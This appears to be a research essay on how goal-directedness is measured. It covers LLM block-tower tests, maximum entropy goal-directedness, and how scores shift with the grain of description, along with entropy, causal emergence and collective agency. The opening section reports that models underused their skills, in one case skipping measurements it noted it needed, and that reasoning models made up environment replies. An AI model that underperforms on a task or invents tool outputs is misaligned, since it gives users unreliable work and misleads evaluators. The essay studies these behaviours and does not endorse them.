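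- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build those towers, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

They also tested each model on the separate subtasks. For Information Gathering, they recorded the model's errors when its only task was to estimate a block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 17.2 cm and the model 16.1 cm, GD would be (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15) = 0.5.

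The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. It left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. Most of the eight were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but no better than the others at the full Plan and Execute task, and this gap lowered their goal-directedness scores.

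The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but performance still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. Longer prompts don't seem to be the main reason for this shortfall either, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation.

This is good evidence that the models did worse than their separate skills allowed, but weaker evidence that lack of effort was the cause. Everitt and colleagues assume that the models knew how to combine the subtasks, which the logs mostly support, and that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might take fewer measurements because it was pursuing another goal.

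In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that a system can behave as if it had one goal because doing so serves another. They supplement behavioural tests by reading the network's internal activations.

### What an observer has to choose first

None of these measures gives a number until someone has settled how finely to describe the system and its goal.

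| Choice | MEG | Agents and devices | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action labels | The possible values of D | Up, down, left and right | Commands to measure or move a block; finished towers for the random baseline |
| Observations | The variables D depends on | Cell ahead and last move for devices; row and column for agents | The text the model receives |
| Target | T and its possible values | Whether the triangle reaches a given balloon | Height of the tower, or of the lower of two |
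| Time step | One decision | One move | One command, or a whole subtask when testing ability |
| Class of goals | One utility function, a chosen family or every function of T | Four balloons, with or without switching | The goal in the prompt |

A single measure sometimes mixes grains. Orseau and colleagues describe agents by their exact position but devices by the kind of cell in front of them, so their comparison varies the observations as well as whether there is a goal. Everitt and colleagues define random performance as the performance of a policy that picks actions at random, but they calculate it by picking finished towers at random. These baselines may differ, because a model that issued random commands might never finish a tower. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a task can often be divided into subtasks in several ways, and that a full score under one division doesn't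 guarantee full goal-directedness.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that attributing agency requires choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard concentrate on how finely to specify the goal. Winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, but the same play may fit both. A mouse going for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can draw these distinctions precisely outside toy examples. An observer can distinguish some of these goals by changing the situation, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food, but still has to decide which goals to test.

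MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that their own measure, MEG, may depend on whether the target or decision variable is binary or has many possible values. It can also be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to include among the variables. They therefore treat the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

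## How does a goal-directedness score change when only the grain changes?

MacDermott and colleagues don't work out how much maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends on how finely an observer divides the target or the decision, but simple examples with a mouse and some cheese can show this. In each example below, the mouse behaves the same way under every description, and the observer changes one choice at a time. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the two starting scores and ran the CliffWorld experiments. With two actions, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes to it scores 0.69. The other MEG calculations are not theirs but use their definition of MEG as the predictive advantage of a goal over uniform chance. All scores are in nats.

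### Splitting the actions

Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse goes right with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. An observer who lists two actions, "left" and "right", calculates a MEG of 0.193, the same as when the cheese could be on either side.

Another observer lists walking, trotting and running to the right as three separate actions. With "left", that makes four labels, each with probability 1/4 under uniform chance. A mouse that picked labels at random would reach the cheese 75% of the time, so reaching it 80% of the time is barely better than chance, and MEG drops to 0.007. If the observer splits "left" into three gaits instead, random picking would reach the cheese only 25% of the time, and MEG rises to 0.666.

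| Labels | Share of labels that lead right | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1/2 | 0.193 |
| Left, three right gaits | 3/4 | 0.007 |
| Three left gaits, right | 1/4 | 0.666 |
| Three left gaits, three right gaits | 1/2 | 0.193 |

A simple rule covers all four rows. Suppose that n_R of the n labels lead right and n_L lead left. All the right labels have the same utility, so the model policy gives them equal probabilities. If it goes right with total probability p, each right label gets p/n_R and each left label gets (1 − p)/n_L. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then

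0.8 × ln(p/n_R) + 0.2 × ln((1 − p)/n_L),

which is highest at p = 0.8, and some value of the rationality parameter β produces exactly that p. Subtracting the uniform prediction, ln(1/n), gives

MEG = 0.8 × ln[0.8 / (n_R/n)] + 0.2 × ln[0.2 / (n_L/n)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the frequencies of the outcomes are from their shares of the labels. How often the mouse uses each gait doesn't matter, because the goal doesn't distinguish between gaits. The rule holds whenever there are only two outcomes and each action leads to a definite one. With more outcomes and a fixed utility function, a single β may not match all the frequencies, and MEG can then be lower than the divergence.

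With four right gaits, 4/5 of the labels lead right, which matches how often the mouse goes right, so MEG is 0. With five, MEG is 0.004, but the best β is now negative. The mouse goes right less often than chance, so the model that predicts it best describes a mouse that avoids the cheese.

We can't tell from the list of labels whether the mouse really chooses among gaits. If it does, these numbers are defensible, because a mouse with no interest in cheese might well go right 75% of the time, and 80% would be weak evidence that this one wants the cheese. But the observer could also have split "right" by which foot the mouse moves first, and the score would have changed again.

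### Duplicate options

Choice theory has a similar problem with duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats. A standard choice model gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 1/2 each. Adding "feline" with the same value changes the probability of each word to 1/3, even though people's preferences haven't changed. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, considers a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A standard choice model puts about 91% of the probability on those ten.

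Pitis traces the problem to a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In his version, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on which other actions are available. If there are at least three actions and better actions must have higher probabilities, the principle permits only the exponential form that MEG uses. The principle is reasonable when the options are truly separate, but not when they are three ways of going right.

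In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond to duplicate options. They showed participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a route around it. One group chose between a route on the left and an equally short one on the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group had two more routes on the right, similar to the first, and 41% went left. The exponential model, fitted to the first group, predicted that only 23% of the second group would go left, which was significantly different from the observed 41%. Treating the three right routes as one option predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from 41%. The second group had only 37 people, so the extra routes may still have had a small effect.

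The same 41% gives a MEG score of 0.016 when the labels are the two sides, and 0.061 when they are the finer list of four routes. The best model also changes, from a slight preference for the right to a stronger preference for the left.

### Refining the target

The effect of changing the target is more predictable, at least if the observer allows every utility function of the target and takes the highest score. Suppose the mouse can step onto any of four squares, two on the left and two on the right, and always chooses the one on the far right. Its four actions stay the same when the target changes. MEG is ln 2 = 0.69 if the target is the side the mouse ends up on, because half the actions lead to the right side, and ln 4 = 1.39 if the target is the exact square. A mouse that chose both right squares equally often would score 0.69 for either target.

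Refining the target can never lower this score. Any utility function of the side is also a utility function of the square, with the same value for both squares on each side. The finer target adds candidate utility functions without removing any, so the maximum stays the same or rises. The same result follows from MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on intermediate goals, because the action gives no further information about the side once the square is known. Their proof assigns each value of the intermediate variable the average utility of the targets it may lead to. Each square is on only one side, so here that average is just the utility of that side.

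Coarsening the target alone therefore can't raise this version of MEG, whereas coarse-graining a system can raise its effective information (EI). Refining the target never lowers the score, so an observer who wants a high score has a reason to keep refining it, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that one can always specify a goal more finely.

If the observer fixes the utility function, the score can rise or fall. Suppose the mouse still always goes to the far right square, and the observer counts k of the four squares, including that one, as success. MEG is then ln(4/k).

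| Squares that count as success | MEG for that goal | MEG for the best function of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.39 |

But for a mouse that uses both right squares equally often, the wider goal, "reach the right side", scores higher, at 0.69. "Reach the far right square" scores only 0.14 because the mouse misses that square half the time.

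### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues widened a goal in a similar way in CliffWorld, their 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. The goal square is worth 10, cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. They extended the goal from one square to as many as four, found an optimal policy for each version, and calculated MEG for the actual reward and for an unknown utility function represented by a neural network.

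| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward fell as the task became easier. They explain that more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when other squares would do, so a narrower goal predicts that policy better than the actual reward does. The four-square mouse shows the same pattern.

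The experiment is weaker evidence about grain than it looks, because the policy changed along with the goal. This may be why the score for the actual reward rises again, from 16.8 to 18.9, when the goal grows from three squares to four. The search also fell short of the maximum with one goal square. The actual reward depends only on the agent's position, so it is one of the possible utility functions, and the true maximum over all of them must be at least 37.8, but the search averaged only 34.3.

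Their other experiment was about competence, but it gives a cleaner comparison. The agent took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise.

| ε | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown utility function | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |

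Both scores fall almost to 0 as the policy becomes more random, as they should. Within each column, though, the policy is the same and only the permitted goals differ. The actual reward distinguishes three kinds of square (goal, cliff and the rest), while the unknown utility function can give every square its own value. At ε = 0.1, this freedom raises the score from 2.4 to 26.1. Some of the increase comes from choosing new values for the three kinds of square, so refinement alone may not account for all of it.

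### Coarsening the observations

Suppose now that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and that the mouse sees it and always goes to it. MEG is 0.69. If the cheese's position is left out of the model, all that remains is that the mouse goes left half the time and right half the time. In this model, going either way has a 50% chance of finding the cheese, so no policy is better than any other and MEG is 0, even though the mouse behaves exactly as before.

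The observer could notice the mistake, because the coarse model predicts that the mouse finds the cheese half the time, while the mouse actually finds it every time. As with partitions of a Markov chain, MEG depends on which cases the observer merges. Suppose there are four possible positions, numbered from left to right, with two on each side. Merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves MEG at 0.69, because the mouse does the same thing in both positions of each pair. Merging 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 lowers it to 0.

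Coarser observations can also raise the score. For example, the cheese could be back on the right and weigh either 1 gram or 10 grams, with equal probability. The utility is the weight of cheese the mouse gets, and the mouse goes right 80% of the time in both cases. If the model includes the weight of the piece, one value of β has to fit both cases. A β that predicts 80% for the large piece predicts only 53% for the small one, and the best compromise gives a MEG of 0.117. If the observer ignores the weight of each piece, only the average weight matters, a single β predicts 80% exactly, and MEG rises to 0.193.

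The finer description includes evidence against the goal that the coarse one leaves out. A mouse that wanted as many grams as possible should try harder for the large piece, and this one does not. The gain also depends on fixing the utility function in advance. If the observer can choose one that values both pieces equally, MEG is 0.193 with the size included.

### Merging time steps

Suppose the mouse has to turn right at three junctions in a row to reach the cheese, and always does. If the observer describes the trip as three decisions, each with two possible actions, MEG is 3 × ln 2 = 2.08. If the observer describes the whole trip as one choice between going to the cheese and going elsewhere, MEG is ln 2 = 0.69.

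The score drops because the observer merges the seven routes that miss the cheese into one label, which raises the successful route's share of the labels from 1/8 to 1/2. The longer time step doesn't cause the drop. Three binary turns make eight possible routes, and an observer who describes the trip as one choice among those eight again gets ln 8, or 2.08. In a maze without randomness, describing the trip turn by turn or as one choice among eight routes gives the same score for any policy if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up.

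The difference is even larger for an imperfect mouse. If it turns right with probability 0.8 at each junction, it reaches the cheese 51% of the time. Random turns would reach it only 12.5% of the time, and MEG is 0.44. If we instead model the whole route as a single choice between the cheese and elsewhere, a random choice would reach the cheese 50% of the time, and MEG is 0.0003.

It seems right that a longer task can earn a higher score, but this means scores for different tasks are comparable only if the tasks are divided into decisions in a similar way.

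### Neurons and the whole mouse

An observer can also describe the mouse by its parts. Suppose three neurons vote independently for left or right and the mouse follows the majority. For the mouse to go right 80% of the time, each neuron has to vote right with probability about 0.713. Treated as an agent choosing between two votes, each neuron has a MEG of 0.094 for getting the cheese, less than half the whole mouse's 0.193.

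Comparing a single neuron with the whole mouse changes the agent's boundary as well as the grain, because when one neuron is the agent, the other two belong to its surroundings. To change only the grain, we can keep all three neurons inside the agent and describe it as making one choice among eight voting patterns. Four of these patterns send the mouse right, so MEG is 0.193, the same as for the two directions. The single neuron's lower score therefore comes from moving the boundary, and it isn't evidence that goal-directedness emerges at the level of the whole mouse.

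The eight patterns can also represent three separate decisions, each made without information about the other neurons' votes. The model policies must then be independent too, and MEG is 3 × 0.094 = 0.28, which is higher than the score for the whole mouse. The single-choice model spreads its probability evenly over the four patterns that send the mouse right, while the independent-vote model predicts that all three neurons will often vote right together, so it predicts the votes better. The neurons behave the same way in both cases, but the observer makes a different assumption about what they could have coordinated.

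### The same baseline problem as in effective information

MEG compares a policy with a uniform distribution over the listed actions, and EI sets a system to each of its listed states with equal probability. Listing the same possibilities more finely can therefore change both scores. Splitting the state that stays put in the four-state system into three states that shuffle among themselves raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1, although the coarse dynamics stay the same. Splitting "right" into three gaits lowers MEG from 0.193 to 0.007, although the mouse still goes right 80% of the time.

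Aaronson objected that EI uses a new uniform distribution at each scale, when the coarse distribution should come from the fine one. The equivalent rule for MEG is to choose a baseline for one list of actions and use a matching baseline for the other. If the four labels have probability 1/4 each, the matching baseline for two labels is 3/4 for right and 1/4 for left. If the two labels have probability 1/2 each, a matching baseline for four labels gives 1/6 to each right gait and 1/2 to left. These are the same probabilities that gave the fine and coarse descriptions of the four-state system the same EI.

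| Description | Baseline of 3/4 right, 1/4 left | Baseline of 1/2 right, 1/2 left |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels | 0.007 | 0.193 |
| Two labels | 0.007 | 0.193 |

When both descriptions use the same baseline, their scores agree, as they did for EI. The scores of 0.193 and 0.007 differed only because the mouse was compared with a different chance baseline in each description.

The uniform distribution serves a different purpose in each measure, and I think it is harder to defend in MEG. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of research on causal emergence, mentions the concern that there is no empirical basis for preferring the uniform distribution in EI. Hoel can appeal to randomized trials, because an experimenter can choose to set each state equally often. In MEG, the uniform distribution describes an imaginary mouse with no goal, and nobody chooses how such a mouse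 would behave. The problem matters less if an observer uses the same list of actions throughout, for example to compare two mice in the same maze.

### Attempts to remove the dependence

The simplest idea is to divide MEG by its maximum. For one decision the maximum is ln n, so this is like dividing EI by log₂ n to get what Hoel calls effectiveness. A perfect mouse then scores 1 whether the observer describes its trip as three turns or one choice. But this doesn't solve the problem with gaits, and it creates a new one, because splitting both directions equally now lowers the score. The last column of the table uses a fixed baseline instead, and assumes that the mouse goes right 60% of the time when there is no cheese.

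| Labels | MEG | MEG / ln n | Score against the 60% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 0.193 | 0.278 | 0.092 |
| Left, three right gaits | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.092 |
| Three left gaits, right | 0.666 | 0.481 | 0.092 |
| Three left gaits, three right gaits | 0.193 | 0.108 | 0.092 |

Dividing by the score of a mouse that always gets the cheese works slightly better. It gives 0.278 whenever the observer splits both directions equally, but it still gives 0.024 with three right gaits and 0.481 with three left gaits. After either normalization, the score also no longer measures an amount of evidence, as MEG does, because one correct turn can count for as much as a hundred.

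Penalizing complicated utility functions, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as an option, addresses the grain of the target but not of the actions. Suppose the penalty is ln 4 nats for naming one of four squares and ln 2 for naming one of two sides. If a mouse goes once to the far right square, both goals score 0, because each penalty equals the amount the goal explains. After ten such trips, the square scores 12.5 and the side 6.2. The finer goal should score higher here, because the mouse never uses the other right square. If the mouse instead splits the ten trips equally between the two right squares, the side still scores 6.2, but the far right square scores only 0.05. Using this penalty is better than automatically rewarding finer goals.

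But the observer has to decide how large a penalty each goal gets. The penalties would be different in a language with a short word for "far right square" and no word for "right side". The penalty also can't help with gaits, because the utility function is the same in every row of the table.

Another approach is to group similar actions. Pitis describes the nested logit model, which chooses a group and then an action within it. Under his formula, a group of n equally good actions counts as n^r separate actions, where r is a setting between 0 and 1. For his eleven replies, the ten paraphrases together get 91% of the probability at r = 1, 76% at r = 1/2 and 50% at r = 0. Bobu and colleagues instead give a route less weight the more other routes resemble it. Treating the gaits in each direction as one option would bring all four MEG scores back to 0.193. But someone still has to decide which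 actions are similar and how much the similarity matters. Bobu and colleagues use a sample of routes to calculate how close two routes must be to count as similar, but they first have to choose which features to compare.

The observer can avoid these decisions about actions by measuring how often the mouse takes each action when there is no cheese, and using those frequencies as the baseline instead of uniform chance. Splitting a label then splits its baseline probability too, so the score stays at 0.092 in every row. The same method works for time steps. Suppose that a mouse without cheese to find turns either way equally often at each of the three junctions, so it takes the successful route 1/8 of the time. A mouse that always takes that route then scores 2.08, even if the observer describes the trip as a single choice.

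Pitis notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, already uses a reference policy like this. The reference is usually the model as it was before RLHF, and the method penalizes departures from it. An observer could score a trained model against the same reference, but any goal the model already had before RLHF would then be part of the baseline and would not count toward the score.

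A fixed baseline doesn't settle which target and observations to use, and ignoring the size of the cheese would still raise the score. The baseline also requires an experiment that may be difficult to run, and the result depends on what the experimenter removes. A mouse that goes right 80% of the time with or without cheese scores 0 against its own behaviour without cheese. That score correctly indicates that the mouse isn't going right for the cheese, but it may be going right because that side of the cage is warmer. To find out, the experimenter would have to change the temperature instead.

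## Can a goal exist at a coarse scale and at no finer one?

In the mouse examples, changing the grain changed the score, and a badly chosen description could reduce it to 0. A stronger claim is that goals always vanish once a description is fine enough, however well chosen it is. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues from physics for something close to this.

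### Many starting states and few end states

A system that pursues a goal can reach it from many starting points. A self-driving car gets to the same car park from anywhere in the city, whatever the traffic. Pursuing a goal therefore takes many starting states to few end states, and someone who sees only the car in the car park can't tell where it came from. Entropy, here the uncertainty about the car's position, falls. Samengo also holds the converse, that an observer can ascribe a goal to a system whenever its entropy falls. The observer has to vary the starting point to show that entropy falls, so one trip to the car park isn't enough.

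But the fundamental laws of physics are reversible. Two different complete states of a closed system never lead to the same state, so a complete description can't contain any such narrowing.

A system of two bits, one visible and one hidden, shows how a goal can appear anyway. At each step the bits swap values.

| Start (visible, hidden) | End (visible, hidden) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
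| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four states has a different successor, so the dynamics are reversible. If the hidden bit always starts at 0, only the first two rows apply. The visible bit then ends at 0 from either start, as if that were its goal. If it is also equally likely to start at 0 or 1, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, while the entropy of the hidden bit rises from 0 to 1. The entropy of the pair stays at 1 bit.

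A second swap would undo the first. To keep returning the visible bit to 0 after new disturbances, the system needs a fresh hidden bit set to 0 each time and somewhere to put the used ones. Samengo compares this to metabolism, in which an animal takes in highly ordered glucose and oxygen and gives off less ordered carbon dioxide, water and heat.

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass to the left but not to the right, so all the gas ends up on the left wherever the molecules started. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that its goal is to shrink. If the observer includes the demon, the entropy stays constant, because the demon's memory still records where the molecules came from. She concludes that observers create agents by choosing which variables to include.

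Her examples mostly concern the agent's boundary. In the two-bit system, the arithmetic is the same whether the hidden bit belongs to the surroundings or is an internal part that nobody tracks. In the first case the observer has drawn a boundary, and in the second the observer has coarsened the description.

Reversibility, however, rules out only the goal of bringing a whole closed system to one exact state from several different starting states. Most goals concern just some of the variables, and reversibility doesn't rule those out. Someone who tracks both bits can still see that the visible one is 0 at the end of both rows. Any goal defined over a coarse variable is also defined over the fine states, which is why refining the target never lowered the mouse's best score.

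The criterion is also very permissive. A cup of coffee would have a goal, because it cools to room temperature however hot it starts. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough, however trivial. She adds that people usually ascribe a purpose only if the source of order is hidden or would take too many resources to represent, and if the ascription helps them predict what will happen. If the demon acted only on some days, "the gas wants to shrink" would be a poor predictor, and the observer would need a better model.

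### Optimizing systems

In 2020 Alex Flint, who works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a criterion that requires more than a fall in entropy. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller target set, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. For example, a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess is an optimizing system, because it still reaches the answer if a programmer overwrites the guess while it is running. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest.

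Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. A ball with a robot that lifts it over barriers is a stronger one, because the ball reaches the bottom despite more kinds of disturbance. A tree also qualifies, since it regrows after losing a branch, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint therefore applies his definition to whole systems and doesn't require separating an agent from its surroundings.

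This removes the dependence on the agent's boundary but not the dependence on grain. In the two-bit system, the starting states (0, 0) and (1, 0) lead to the end states (0, 0) and (0, 1). Both sets contain two complete states, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. It is smaller only if the observer counts values of the visible bit, which go from two to one. Flint considers a related difficulty, that any closed system eventually runs out of power, and suggests assuming an outside power source. An open system can pass the information it loses to its surroundings, but then the result depends on the boundary again.

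Readers of Flint's essay noticed that an observer can also enlarge the basin by listing extra variables. Listing three more bits that the dynamics always reset to 0 makes the basin eight times larger but leaves the target set the same size. Similarly, listing three ways of going left raised the mouse's score, although the mouse usually went right. *Defining optimization*, a research group's outline of the problem, states that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

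### What does an atomic description of an agent leave out?

In his 2017 essay *Agent Above, Atom Below*, Hoel made the more ambitious claim that agents, with their intentions and goals, causally emerge from the underlying physics. He argued that any description of an agent in terms of atoms will capture its causes poorly, and he had in mind two properties of agents that disappear at finer scales.

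One reason a goal might exist only at a coarse scale is that agents maintain themselves while their material changes. A body constantly exchanges atoms with its surroundings, so a description that follows particular atoms soon no longer describes the body. Hoel calls the general problem a lack of "causal fit", which occurs, for instance, when a relationship between fine states decays immediately but the corresponding relationship between coarse states lasts.

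The other property is purposeful action, which Hoel illustrates with Romeo. If a wall blocks one route to Juliet, Romeo takes another, so where he ends up doesn't depend much on the path. The causal relationships behind this run partly through the outside world, because what Romeo does changes what he sees next, which changes the state of his brain. Hoel compares this to connecting the outputs of a feedforward neural network back to its inputs, which creates causal paths that the isolated network didn't have. In Romeo's case the environment makes the connection, so nobody could find these relationships by examining his brain alone, however closely. Hoel takes no position on whether the relationships are truly purposeful or only appear to be.

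Hoel argued that both properties make agents good candidates for causal emergence, which at the time meant a gain in effective information (EI) at a coarser scale. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he described causal emergence as a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". One reader asked him how agents could emerge from atoms if atomic descriptions of them always fail. Hoel replied that he meant a relation between scales, like the one between a circuit's logical functions and the simple gates that make it up, and not emergence over time, as when something complex grows out of something simple.

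Romeo's case doesn't show that a coarse scale is needed. Examining his brain alone misses the relationships because the boundary is too narrow, and a description of every atom in Romeo and Verona would include them. Hoel said he would have liked the space to define these relationships more formally, and suggested measuring how much a system's internal causal structure changes when the system is exposed to its environment. That measure also compares two boundaries rather than two grains.

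The step from EI to goals is weaker still, because a system can have either without the other. In the four-state system, where states 1, 2 and 3 shuffle and state 4 stays put, merging the shuffling states raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1. Yet the system doesn't approach anything, because it never moves between {1,2,3} and state 4.

The two-bit system is the opposite case. If the hidden bit always starts at 0, the visible bit reaches 0 from either start. Its present value therefore can't be inferred from its next one, and its EI is 0. A description of both bits has an EI of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. So EI is highest for the description in which nothing converges and lowest for the one in which the goal appears. The same conflict arises beyond this example, because reaching one end from many starts, which Samengo and Flint look for in a goal, also counts as degeneracy, which lowers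 EI.

EI does better if the goal is one of the variables. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 18°C or 22°C equally often, and the room always reaches the chosen temperature. The mutual information between the setting and the final temperature is then 1 bit, whatever the starting temperature. That is a good reason to include the setting in a causal account of the room. But the observer had to identify the setting as the goal before calculating anything, and a similar calculation would give 1 bit for a light switch.

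Hoel and Samengo do agree about one case, a time-reversible system taken as a whole. Hoel finds no causal emergence there because EI is already at its maximum, and Samengo finds no goals because the system's states don't converge.

### Learning in gene networks

If causal emergence is related to agency, it might increase when a system learns. Watson (2023) argues that an ability belongs to a whole system, and not just to its parts or its designer, if the system acquired it through experience by changing how its parts are related. The whole doesn't need its own reward function to do this. In Watson's view, cells and organisms can then be more agential than their parts in a measurable sense, even though their behavior still depends on their parts' behavior.

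In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (2025), Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin tested how training affects causal emergence in models of gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that raise or lower one another's activity. They trained 29 models, derived from biological data, much as Pavlov trained his dogs, by pairing a neutral stimulus with one that already triggered a response until the neutral stimulus triggered it alone. They measured causal emergence before, during and after training using information decomposition, which compares the whole with its parts. Causal emergence more than doubled on average, although the size of the change varied widely between networks.

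This is evidence that learning can make a network more integrated, but not that the networks acquired goals, because the researchers didn't test whether attributing a goal to the networks would predict what they do. A conditioned response may be only a new reflex. The measure can also be high in systems that pursue nothing, such as the ring of five cells whose parity never changes. The study compares the same network before and after training, so it doesn't show that a coarse description of a trained network has a higher EI than a fine one.

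### When is a group an agent?

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from goals instead of causal strength. They worry that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has alone. They ask when a model with one agent is a valid causal abstraction of a model with many, meaning that interventions on the coarse model match interventions on the fine one.

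In the models of Jørgensen and colleagues, every variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it responds to other variables. A decision's mechanism is its policy. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it meets that standard for every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response as the standard, which requires the policy to have the highest expected utility with everything else held fixed.

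By this definition, anything is an agent for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because every policy then does equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A mouse that learns to turn left after an experimenter moves the cheese to the left meets this condition. A thermostat with a fixed rule doesn't, because it would still switch on in a cold room even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler.

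The extra condition tests for adaptation more than for a goal. A mechanism that changes with its surroundings for any reason counts as a non-trivial agent for the utility function that assigns everything the same value. To learn anything about a system's goal, an observer also has to find a utility function that rules out some of the things the system might have done.

### The actor and the critic

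Their clearest example is a common design in reinforcement learning that has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic is trained only to make its estimates accurate, whether the reward is high or low.

Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The better state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the worse state with probability 0.1. The critic minimizes its squared error by estimating each action's average reward, and that average depends on which state is better.

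| Better state | Estimate for action 0 | Estimate for action 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.26 | 0.66 | Action 1 |
| State 0 | 0.74 | 0.34 | Action 0 |

The actor chooses the action with the higher expected reward in both cases, although neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its own objective. If someone replaced the critic's estimates with false ones, the actor would follow them and might choose the worse action.

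The coarse model leaves out the critic. It contains one decision, one state and one reward, and its single agent chooses the action that maximizes expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is a valid abstraction, meaning that both models give the same action whenever someone changes how actions lead to states or how states lead to rewards. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model in 2023, but hadn't shown why it was legitimate. The proof explains why the system as a whole clearly acts as if it has an incentive to influence the state, even though a standard test on the causal graph suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

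This is a better case of a goal at a coarse scale than anything that follows from reversibility or EI, because no part of the system has the goal. Anyone who has the fine model can still work out that the chosen action maximizes reward. But no single decision in that model would keep maximizing reward under every intervention, because one possible intervention falsifies the critic's estimates. The coarse model passes because it has no counterpart for that intervention. The boundary also differs, because the agent that maximizes reward is the actor and critic together, not the actor alone. As with the mouse and its neurons, comparing a part with the whole doesn't isolate the effect of grain.

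### When can no new agent appear?

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, their Proposition 16. It gives conditions under which a coarse decision can't be a non-trivial agent:

- The coarse model is a valid abstraction, and every setting of its mechanisms has at least one counterpart in the fine model.
- The coarse model doesn't merge any of the values that the decision directly depends on.
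- Each fine mechanism that makes up the decision keeps the same rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If the parts never change their rules, they respond to any given observation in the same way in every setting. The coarse decision is a function of what the parts do, so the coarse policy can't change either. A group of thermostats with fixed rules therefore can't form a single agent that changes its policy when someone replaces the heaters with coolers.

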